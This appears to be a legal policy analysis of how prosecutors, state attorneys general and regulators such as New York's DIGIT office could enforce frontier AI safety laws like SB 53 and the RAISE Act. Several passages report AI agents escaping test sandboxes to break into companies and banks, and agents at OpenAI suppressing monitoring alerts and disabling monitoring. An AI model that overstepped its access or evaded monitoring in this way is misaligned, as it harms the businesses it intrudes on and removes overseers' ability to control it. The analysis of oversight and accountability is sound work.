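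As far as anyone has shown, the intentions of the engineers who started the test concerned only machines inside a sandbox, an isolated testing environment. Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew at the time the facts that made their access unauthorized. Leonard Bailey, former head of a cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told CyberScoop that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the present statute. Kiran Raj, a former senior department official, said in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* that it would be a stretch to say any of the companies intended the attacks, and hard to attribute an agent's intent to its developer.

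Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, disagrees. He argues in the CyberScoop article that only the first company to suffer such an incident could plead ignorance, and that after several incidents a developer knows what its agents can do. This argument also has a statistical version. Suppose, for illustration, that each test run has a 0.5 percent chance of leading to an unauthorized break-in, and that a developer who knows this carries out 1,000 independent runs. The chance of at least one break-in is then 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3 percent, so in ordinary language the developer knows that one will happen.

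A court would probably not call this intentional access. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly certain that some worker will die, but that does not mean it intends to kill anyone. The developer is more naturally described as reckless, meaning that it knew of a serious risk and took it anyway. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, told the Los Angeles Times that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. The CFAA does make it an offence to cause damage recklessly, but the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally, so the same problem arises.

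A prosecutor would have a better case with evidence from during the attack. If an engineer noticed that agents had reached a real company's servers, and then gave them more credentials or restarted the run so they could finish, the engineer's own actions might violate the CFAA. Without such evidence, the statute seems poorly suited to punishing a developer whose agents escape. Congress could add an offence of reckless testing, though Bailey questioned whether a change would help, because laws like the CFAA are meant to be neutral about technology.

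### Lying to the government and destroying evidence

False-statement cases avoid most of this difficulty because the alleged crime is something a person wrote or said. Section 1001 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government. It also covers using a trick or scheme to conceal a material fact. The speaker does not have to be under oath. A statement is material if it could influence an official decision, whether or not it did. The maximum sentence is normally five years.

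A reporting duty makes this charge easier to prove. Staying silent is generally not concealment unless the law requires disclosure, which a reporting rule does. A reporting form also commits the developer to a specific, dated and signed claim. If a developer writes that it discovered an intrusion on 12 May, but a message from its head of security describes the same intrusion on 3 May, those two documents provide most of the evidence. The prosecutor does not need to prove that the intrusion hurt anybody or explain why a model behaved as it did. However, the prosecutor must still show that whoever signed the form knew the date was wrong, which is hard if the security team never told them.

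Badly designed reporting forms can make it harder to prosecute developers for false statements. California doesn't require developers to state when they discovered an incident, so one that reports late may be able to conceal the delay without writing anything false. An ambiguous question can also ruin a case. If a form asks whether the company "lost control" of a model without defining the phrase, a defendant can claim to have understood it differently.

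Section 1001 also covers only federal matters, which ordinarily exclude reports to offices in California, New York and Illinois. A lie in one of those reports would usually be a case for state prosecutors under state law. New York, for instance, makes it a crime to knowingly file a false written document with a public office. Federal prosecutors would have to rely on statements to federal bodies, such as answers to the FBI or to an authorized congressional investigation. A federal reporting duty would therefore create criminal exposure that the state laws mostly do not, even without a criminal penalty of its own.

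Prosecutors can bring obstruction charges under section 1519 of the same title against anyone who knowingly destroys, alters or falsifies a record to impede a federal investigation. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The investigation need not have started if the person acted in contemplation of it. Prosecutors need to show that the record existed, that a particular person tampered with it, and that the person did so to obstruct the investigation. Useful evidence would include a backup of the missing file, a notice telling staff to preserve it, and a message explaining why someone deleted it. An automatic deletion policy in place long before the incident would help the defence, unless someone deliberately left it running after learning of the investigation.

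AI agents could make missing records harder to interpret. According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Before investigators can accuse an employee of removing a log, they may have to rule out that an agent did it.

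Prosecuting an incomplete response to a subpoena as obstruction would require evidence that somebody corruptly held back material the subpoena covered. Investigators usually deal with such a response by asking a judge to order a fuller one. In a civil suit against OpenAI, California complains that the company answered its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). No court has tested that claim, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state.

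### What federal and state prosecutors have done

FBI director Kash Patel described autonomous hacking as "the new frontier" when he testified to Congress in September 2026. When Senator Josh Hawley, who had opened his own investigation, asked him about it, Patel replied that the bureau had to use its resources against people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", the Los Angeles Times reported. If the FBI followed this approach strictly, it would have almost no reason to investigate frontier developers, since they don't build models for crime. But Patel's example was a criminal who modifies a lawful model, which is different from a company that loses control of its own test. His answer at a hearing also doesn't bind the bureau as a written policy might.

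Attorney General Todd Blanche was less restrictive. He said that the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone associated with it who violated criminal law. Neither the department nor the FBI appears to have announced a criminal investigation of a frontier developer between October and early December 2026. In October, federal prosecutors did bring a case in which a developer was the alleged victim, accusing a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The case is conventional and needs no new theory of intent, because the engineer allegedly meant to obtain secrets.

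State prosecutors have been more willing to investigate developers. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced that his Office of Statewide Prosecution was investigating OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors had read ChatGPT's conversations with the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. Uthmeier said the chatbot had advised Ikner on guns and ammunition, and on when and where he would find more people on campus (FOX 13 Tampa Bay, *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). The company also said that it had itself identified the account and passed the information to the police.

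Florida's legal theory is that anyone who aids or counsels a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. Uthmeier said that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person, the same substitution Ohm made for the hacking agents. But aiding a crime in Florida requires intending that the crime take place, and nobody has suggested that an OpenAI employee knew what Ikner was planning. The subpoenas suggest that prosecutors were looking for evidence of what people at the company knew. According to *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), prosecutors asked for two years of policies on users' threats and on reporting crimes to the police, and for charts of the company's managers on three dates. These records might show that managers tolerated a known danger, which could support a negligence claim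 much more easily than a murder charge.

The investigation has produced no reported charge so far. The state filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, and the Attorney General's Office described the criminal investigation as ongoing (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In September Attorney General James Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*), possibly because his prosecutors doubted that existing law was enough. He was also standing for election that November (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*), and investigating a famous company brings publicity whether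 or not it leads to a charge.

Ikner's lawyers in the murder case want the state to hand over what its investigation has gathered about ChatGPT, including anything that bears on his guilt or punishment. WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing* described a hearing about the evidence on 1 December. His trial is due to begin in June 2027, and the state is seeking the death penalty. The more responsibility prosecutors assign to the chatbot, the more material the defence may have to argue for a lighter sentence.

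Arizona's investigation relates more directly to the hacking incidents. On 18 November Attorney General Kris Mayes said her office was criminally investigating OpenAI and other AI companies over the apparent infiltration of banks by rogue agents. She declined to name the other companies or the banks, according to NDTV's *Arizona Investigates OpenAI, Other AI Firms Over Possible Rogue Agents*. Her office is considering whether violations of state law are continuing. If they are, each further intrusion after the companies learned of the investigation would strengthen an argument like Kajunju's about knowledge, but prosecutors would still have to fit the case to the wording of a particular state offence.

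### The Boeing 737 MAX prosecution

Boeing's case is a useful precedent because the alleged crime was deceiving a safety regulator about complicated software. Boeing's 737 MAX had a system called MCAS that could automatically push the plane's nose down. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had misled the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decided how much training airline pilots needed, concealing that MCAS could operate at low speeds. The FAA group left MCAS out of its final report, so airline manuals and training materials also omitted it. MCAS activated in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that together killed 346 people.

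In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but suspended the charge under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, of which only $243.6 million was a criminal penalty. The rest was $1.77 billion in compensation for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The department noted that the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior management had not facilitated it, but under corporate liability the conduct of two pilots was enough to expose the whole company. The only person prosecutors charged was one of those pilots, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

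The agreement gave prosecutors a supervisory role. Boeing had to improve its programme for detecting fraud, meet lawyers from the department's Fraud Section at least every three months, and send them yearly reports. It did not have to accept an independent monitor. On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place. The FAA grounded about 170 similar planes the next day, and later that month it stopped Boeing from expanding production. The Justice Department took until May to find that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme.

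Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million and spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety under an independent monitor. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December because of the role of diversity policy in choosing the monitor and how little control the court would have over the monitor's work. In May 2025, under a new administration, the Justice Department dropped the guilty plea and signed a $1.1 billion non-prosecution agreement, with a compliance consultant in place of the monitor. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He disagreed with the department that dismissal served the public interest, but concluded that he had no authority to refuse it. Seven years after the first crash, Boeing had not been convicted and nobody had gone to prison.

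A similar case against a frontier developer would require the developer to have deceived an official. Boeing's pilots needed approval from a specialist group at the FAA, and their messages to it became evidence. No federal body approves frontier models in this way, so a developer has fewer occasions to lie to one.

### Whether prosecutors should supervise safety

Critics of such agreements argue that they turn prosecutors into regulators without the training or legal constraints that regulators have. *Prosecutors in the Boardroom* (2011), edited by Anthony Barkow and Rachel Barkow, develops several versions of this complaint. A regulator normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments on it, whereas prosecutors negotiate with a single company in private. Prosecutors also see only the companies they catch, so they may know little about what is normal in the industry. Once the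 agreement ends, they move on to other cases. In Boeing's case, fraud lawyers were supervising a company whose next emergency came from missing bolts. A Fraud Section lawyer would probably be no better at judging whether an AI developer's sandbox was secure.

Defenders can reply that prosecutors don't need to do the technical work themselves. They can require the company to pay for an expert monitor, and it will accept because a conviction may ruin it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen gave up auditing public companies after its conviction for obstruction in 2002. A company also can't treat an executive's prison sentence as a business expense, as it can a fine that shareholders pay.

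But prosecutors usually don't carry out that threat when they settle a case. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied about 300 deferred and non-prosecution agreements from 2001 to 2014 and found that prosecutors charged individual officers or employees in only about a third of them. The Supreme Court reversed Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the trial judge's instructions had not required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then, little of the firm was left. Prosecutors may be reluctant to use a sanction that can destroy a company. Charges against individuals avoid that problem, but they require evidence of personal guilt, and the evidence against Forkner did not persuade his jury.

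The argument for prosecution therefore seems much stronger than the argument for having prosecutors supervise developers. If a developer lied to officials, a criminal case could punish the lie while a technical regulator, if there were one, oversaw the repairs. The Justice Department could still write the repairs into an agreement, but someone who understands the systems should decide whether the company has made them.

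### Duties that suit prosecutors

Besides threatening prison, prosecutors can search a company without warning and compel a reluctant witness to testify by granting immunity. These powers are most useful when people are hiding something. They suit cases where people lie to officials, destroy records they must keep, or deliberately hold back a required incident report, and cases where insiders steal model weights.

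Criminal law is a bad way to enforce most of the other duties. A jury would struggle to decide whether a safety framework was good enough, and many late reports will result from confusion. An indictment also doesn't shut down a dangerous model, and a trial may be years away. A legislature that wants criminal penalties could limit them to knowing falsehoods, deliberate concealment and the destruction of evidence. An engineer who reports an incident promptly but misunderstands its cause would then face little risk of prosecution.

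## Civil suits by state attorneys general

The three state frontier laws rely mainly on attorneys general to sue for penalties. These suits generally avoid the problem prosecutors face of proving intent when an AI agent escapes. But most attorney general offices are staffed by litigators, who are used to proving that a company did something wrong and have less experience supervising what it does next.

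### How a civil case proceeds

An investigation usually starts with a consumer complaint, a news report or an employee's tip. The attorney general's staff can then send the company an investigative subpoena, called a civil investigative demand in some states, which orders it to produce documents or answer questions. The staff don't need probable cause or a judge's permission. But if the company refuses or answers only in part, the attorney general has to ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Arizona's attorney general did this in October 2026, complaining that the gaming company Roblox had given incomplete answers about child safety, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). A developer with good lawyers could probably delay an investigation by months at this stage.

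Companies often negotiate while they hand over documents. If the talks fail, the attorney general files a complaint, a public document that sets out the facts and violations the state alleges and the remedies it wants. This can happen quickly. California served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September 2026 (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company 47 days later (California Department of Justice, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

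Discovery comes next, and in a large case it often takes more than a year. Each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. An attorney general can use discovery to obtain internal messages and test logs that the company withheld earlier, and a judge can order both sides to keep trade secrets confidential. If the case goes to trial in California under the state's main consumer-protection statutes, a judge decides it without a jury.

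Most cases settle, and a settlement can require the company to change its conduct as well as pay. In October 2026 New York and Connecticut settled with a children's health network and its IT contractor, which had allegedly failed to protect patients' records. The two companies agreed to pay $2.7 million, adopt a detailed security programme, and pay another $1.3 million if either breaks the agreement. A similar settlement with a frontier developer could give an attorney general some of a regulator's power over the developer's security, but only if the state has already accused that developer of breaking the law.

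### What SB 53 allows the attorney general to do

The California Legislature attached penalties to four kinds of breach by a large developer:

- failing to publish or send a required document;
- making a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- failing to report a critical safety incident;
- failing to follow its own safety framework.

Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the attorney general decides not to act, neither a district attorney nor a victim can recover it. Smaller frontier developers face no penalty under SB 53 for lying about catastrophic risk or failing to report.

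SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the attorney general much more power. The attorney general could have sued for injunctions, damages and penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat offence. For a model that took $300 million of computing to train, the maximum penalty for a first offence would have been $30 million.

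Developers must send incident reports within 15 days to the Office of Emergency Services, which also coordinates the state's response to disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. They must report an imminent danger within 24 hours to whichever authority is appropriate to the incident, such as a police force or a public safety agency, which need not be that office. A company whose model was attacking a hospital would therefore have to decide whom to call during the emergency, and might reasonably choose the FBI, the local police or a state agency.

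The emergency office must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public, while employees' warnings go to the attorney general. Each office can pass what it receives to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. Neither has to share anything, so the attorney general could receive an employee's warning without knowing that the emergency office had a report of the same incident, or might never learn that a report had arrived late. The list of recipients doesn't mention other states, which could make it harder for California to share a report with New York or Illinois.

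The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public will learn little from them directly. From January 2027, the emergency office must produce a yearly summary of them without names, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' warnings.

California may have to enforce a federal reporting rule. Its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict as SB 53, and a developer can then choose to follow that rule instead. If the developer makes that choice and then doesn't comply with the federal rule, it violates SB 53. The federal rule does not need to require any report to California, so the attorney general might have to enforce a deadline for a document that no state official receives.

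### Why incident reports go to the emergency office

An earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a larger role. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, developers would have reported incidents to the attorney general, who could also have updated the definition of a large developer by regulation. That version treated any theft of model weights as a critical safety incident. By September, legislators had moved incident reporting to the emergency office and removed the attorney general's power to make rules. They had also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and limited reportable thefts to those that result in death or injury.

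The legislative analyses only partly explain the move. In July the committee asked whether the attorney general was the right authority to respond quickly to an imminent threat. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed that developers should notify law enforcement first in such cases. But the attorney general would still have received a report within 15 days, so speed does not explain why legislators later moved the ordinary reports too. In September the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had been narrowed to address opponents' concerns. It listed the loss of the attorney general's rulemaking power among the changes, but not the transfer of incident reports. The September analysis also repeats the July sentence saying that law enforcement is better equipped to respond quickly, but replaces the attorney general with the emergency office. The committee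 apparently did not think the emergency office would be fast enough for an imminent threat either.

Sensible arguments support the transfer, though they may not have motivated it. The emergency office already houses the state's cybersecurity centre and works with police forces and hospitals in other crises. A developer may also be more candid with an office that can't sue it. But the only official who can punish a late or false report no longer receives reports automatically.

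### Older laws with broader remedies

An attorney general can also sue under laws that were not written for frontier AI. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including those that violate another statute, and allows the attorney general to seek an injunction. The attorney general could therefore argue that a developer that ignores its safety framework violates both SB 53 and the Unfair Competition Law, and ask a court to order it to comply. SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law, which supports this argument, but no court seems to have ruled on it.

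The Unfair Competition Law could also be useful in an emergency. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes hours, and a preliminary injunction that lasts until trial. Since *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), California courts have presumed that harm to the public outweighs harm to the defendant if a public body will probably win and is enforcing a law that specifically provides for injunctions. The Unfair Competition Law authorizes injunctions, while SB 53 has no such provision for its safety duties, so the attorney general would have a better chance of getting an order quickly by suing under both laws.

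Penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are at most $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but a company can commit many violations. In a suit against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a judge counted about 275,000 violations of this law and the state's false advertising law. At $1,250 each, the penalty came to $344 million, which an appeals court later reduced to $302 million. A developer that misled hundreds of thousands of subscribers about its safeguards might face a similar calculation. The implant case took almost seven years, from the complaint in 2016 until the US Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in 2023.

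Consumer-protection law works best when a company has deceived its customers. It fits less well when a developer honestly describes poor safeguards, or when an AI agent breaks into a business that never bought anything from the developer. New York has widened its law to cover more of these cases. According to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026), the state's attorney general can now sue over unfair or abusive conduct, not just deception, and is responsible for protecting businesses and non-profits as well as individual consumers.

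Public nuisance is a more speculative theory. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or river, and a court can order whoever caused it to fix it. A state could argue that a developer whose agents repeatedly escape is endangering computer networks that everyone uses. Courts have disagreed about how far to extend this theory. California courts made three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, because it did not think nuisance law should cover the marketing of a lawful product.

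Legislators can write these remedies into a new statute. New York's law on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a relationship, requires operators to detect when users express suicidal thoughts and refer them to a crisis service. The attorney general can seek an injunction even before a violation occurs and can also seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. At that rate, the penalties for a single continuing violation could exceed SB 53's maximum penalty after 67 days.

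Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that numerous states have sued AI companies over harmful conversations with chatbots, and that a few have sued or are considering suits over intrusions by AI agents. So far, they have generally relied on older consumer-protection laws. This is understandable, since New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 2027, but it also suggests that attorneys general would rather use familiar statutes with strong remedies than test a new one.

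### Building technical capacity

California and New York are both adding staff for AI cases. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Reuters that he was building an AI accountability programme, according to EIN Presswire's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. A Romanian report on the same interview, Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*, says the programme will cover AI oversight, accountability and regulation and will strengthen the office's own expertise.

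New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit on 17 November 2026. The unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act, while a financial-services office receives developers' incident reports. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the unit will also help with other investigations involving AI and propose new policies. It belongs to the Economic Justice Division and will work with the attorney general's internet and technology bureau.

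Neither office seems to have published its budget or staff numbers, so it is hard to tell how much either could do. In late November, about a month before it had to start enforcing the RAISE Act, the New York unit was still recruiting attorneys. Lawyers can run an investigation and hire outside experts for a trial, but an office without its own engineers may not know which logs to request.

States also have to compete with developers for the few people who understand frontier models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is a guide to implementing SB 53, produced for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. One of its writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another went to Anthropic, and one of the project's advisers went to OpenAI. Three career moves are weak evidence, but they show that developers recruit from the same small group of experts as the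 state.

### The habits of elected litigators

Attorneys general tend to enforce the law publicly. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office issued a press release about its subpoena to OpenAI, and that same day Cheng (2026) reported him as saying his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic. Publicity can warn other developers and encourage witnesses to come forward. It also gives a company a reason to treat every conversation with the office as preparation for a trial.

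Bonta's office also investigated Elon Musk's company xAI after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualized images. According to Mediafax, he told Reuters that stopping a practice doesn't excuse what a company has already done. This is a reasonable position for a law enforcer, since otherwise a company could break the law without penalty until somebody noticed. But it is very different from the negotiating style that Keith Hawkins found among water-pollution officers.

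Attorneys general also often work together. Forty-two of them reached a $183.5 million settlement with the lease-to-own company Acima in November 2026, as Crowell & Moring reported. Working in a coalition lets a small state join a case it could not afford to bring alone, and a company that settles with most states will usually change its practices everywhere. In *Federalism on Trial* (2015), the political scientist Paul Nolette argued that attorneys general have used such cases to make national policy. That is an advantage if Congress is deadlocked, but companies and residents of other states had no say in electing the officials who negotiate the terms.

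These cases usually provide a remedy only after the harm. In October 2026, Bonta announced a $6 million settlement with the genetic-testing company formerly called 23andMe over a 2023 data breach. The company had gone bankrupt since the breach. The same month, in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, 40 attorneys general raised concerns about users' private conversations. In a 2024 lawsuit, a family had blamed the company's chatbot for a child's death. Shavell's argument about companies that can't pay for the harm they cause also applies to public penalties.

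Critics also object that attorneys general have political incentives. Many later run for governor, which gives them a reason to prefer a famous defendant to a more dangerous but obscure one. Enforcement can also vary between states, so a developer could face a lawsuit in one state for conduct that another state's attorney general considers harmless. It can change after elections too. Thirteen new attorneys general, some of whom campaigned on AI safety, will take office in January 2027.

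The best defence of these offices is that they acted when federal bodies did not. Attorneys general Jeff Jackson, a Democrat from North Carolina, and Derek Brown, a Republican from Utah, set up a joint task force on AI. Jackson justified it by saying that Congress "hasn't put basic protections in place", according to Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force*. Attorneys general from both parties also helped defeat a federal proposal that would have blocked states from enforcing their own AI laws. Elections may also make them more independent of the industry. Bonta sued OpenAI although it is based in San Francisco and is presumably valuable to California's economy. Distrust of Washington does justify state action, but it doesn't show that lawsuits are the best form of it.

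### Duties that need continuous supervision

Civil suits work well for enforcing duties that leave a public record. Anyone can check whether a developer has published a safety framework, and an attorney general can compare the developer's public claims about safety with internal documents obtained by subpoena. Civil suits also work for late incident reports, if the emergency office passes the reports on to the attorney general. A judge can decide these cases without settling difficult questions about how to make a model safe, and a penalty is still useful after a few months' delay.

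A developer's promise to follow its framework is much harder to enforce. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the act provides no systematic way to check compliance. The attorney general has to rely on press reports, employees' tips and suspicion. For example, a developer might promise in its framework to test every model for dangerous cyber capabilities before using it internally. If the developer skips a test and nothing goes wrong, an outsider has almost no chance of finding out.

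Security has the same problem, and the state also needs to find a flaw before a thief does. Someone has to examine access controls regularly and check that the company has made the repairs it promised. An attorney general could get some of this through a settlement that requires an outside assessor, but the settlement would cover one company for a few years. Halting a dangerous model also requires people who already know the system when the emergency begins. A court can order the halt quickly, but only if somebody can explain to the judge within hours what the model is doing and how to stop it safely.

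Ziosi and colleagues consider SB 53 a critical first step and argue that California must strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Newsom also wants to go further, and on 18 November 2026, three days after Bonta sued OpenAI, he released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

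## Regulators in the United States

Regulators can provide some of the continuous supervision that lawsuits lack, because they deal with the same companies year after year, even when they don't suspect wrongdoing. New York is setting up an office to do part of this work for frontier AI, and Illinois will rely partly on private auditors. The closest thing to a federal regulator of frontier developers is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition.

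### What a regulator adds to a lawsuit

An agency needs to know which companies it oversees, who owns them and whom to call in an emergency, so it usually starts by making them register. It can then write rules that add detail to a statute and apply to all of those companies at once. In New York an agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes comments for 60 days and adopts the rule without another vote in the legislature, although companies can ask a court to annul it.

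The biggest difference between regulation and litigation is routine examination. Bank examiners arrive on a schedule, look at samples of records, interview staff and give the bank a confidential list of things to fix, which they check on a later visit. In 2020 examiners from New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) discovered that the lender Residential Mortgage Services had suffered a data breach the year before and never reported it. An attorney general waiting for a tip might never have heard of the breach. The lender paid $1.5 million to settle the case.

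Some regulators can also order a company to stop an activity before anyone is hurt. In February 2023, DFS ordered Paxos, a company it supervised, to stop issuing a digital currency called BUSD, and it did not have to win a lawsuit first. DFS acted because of unresolved problems in how Paxos oversaw its partner Binance.

### Who does what under New York's RAISE Act

The amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates an office within DFS to implement the act. The state calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT.

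Developers must report critical safety incidents to DIGIT, and members of the public can report suspected incidents too. Large developers must also register by filing a disclosure statement, and must send regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. DFS wants each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). These summaries may be the office's best source on unreleased models. Developers often run more advanced models internally than they offer the public, sometimes with fewer safeguards, according to Narayan's *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026). But the developer writes the summary, and the office has no explicit right to see the assessment behind it.

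New York's law avoids two weaknesses of California's. DIGIT must at least consider passing reports to the attorney general, whose ASSET Unit will bring the cases. A developer that chooses to follow a federal reporting rule instead of New York's must send the state a copy of each report at the same time, so the state will receive the documents whose deadlines it enforces.

DIGIT can also write rules. Under the New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), it can consider requiring more information after an incident and having developers send it their safety frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's emergency office has no such broad power. New York's basic incident report has the same four items as California's, so it also omits the date the company found out about the incident.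 DIGIT could add that date by rule, and could also ask for a fuller account, with the relevant logs, a month later.

A rule that sent inspectors into a developer's offices would be harder to defend in court. Since *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York courts have struck down rules when they thought an agency was making policy that should be left to the legislature, and the RAISE Act has no clause on inspections to support such a rule. It also has no clause that lets DIGIT order a company to halt a model.

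DIGIT can punish very little by itself:

| Breach by a large developer | What DIGIT can impose | What the attorney general can sue for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not filing a disclosure statement | $1,000 a day | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Not correcting false information in the statement | $1,000 a day | The same, if the false information means the statement doesn't comply |
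| Not paying its share of the office's costs | The amount owed | No specific penalty |
| Not reporting a critical safety incident | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Making a prohibited false statement about catastrophic risk | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Breaking its own safety framework | Nothing | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

Under the codified text, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the $1,000-a-day penalty that several law firms have reported applies only to the disclosure statement, and only after notice and a hearing. Over a full year it comes to $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The attorney general can probably also sue over a missing statement, since the act requires one. The law firm Wiley reads the act this way in *New York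 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amounts in the last column are maximums, although Davis Wright Tremaine describes the fines as "starting at" $1 million.

The registration rule bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. This is weaker than a licensing requirement, since DIGIT has no stated power to reject a statement because the company is unsafe. If a developer refused to register, the attorney general might get an injunction under an older state law against persistent illegality in business, but the developer could end the case by filing the statement.

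New York legislators have already proposed a stronger version, the "RAISE Act 2.0". The bill would apply the maximum penalties to each day of a violation, so a repeat offence lasting 30 days could cost $90 million, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. It would also require yearly outside audits and make a senior officer certify the company's filings.

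### How a financial regulator got the job

New York's legislature first chose different bodies. Its June 2025 bill would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to both the attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Both would also have received a redacted copy of each developer's safety protocol, and the attorney general could have asked for the full version (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*).

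Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the new office's role to a wish to align with California's law. This explains the shared definitions and thresholds but poorly explains the choice of DFS, because California sends incident reports to its emergency-services office, and the nearest equivalent in New York is the homeland-security division, which DFS replaced. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes a passage from Hochul's approval memo that mentions reports "to the state" without naming a recipient.

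A more likely reason is that Hochul was already planning a central office for digital safety and wanted to put it in a department that supervised technology companies. She announced DIGIT in January 2026, the same month legislators introduced the amendments. This is a guess based on the timing, and nobody seems to have explained the choice publicly. The homeland-security division still has a part in implementing the act, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. Developers must still warn the police or another suitable authority about imminent dangers to life, so the state's emergency response does not depend entirely on a financial regulator.

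### Whether DFS is a good choice

Although DFS is a financial regulator, it has relevant experience. Since 2017 it has enforced rules that require banks, insurers and other licensed firms to run a cybersecurity programme, report serious incidents within 72 hours (the same deadline as in the RAISE Act) and certify every year whether they comply.

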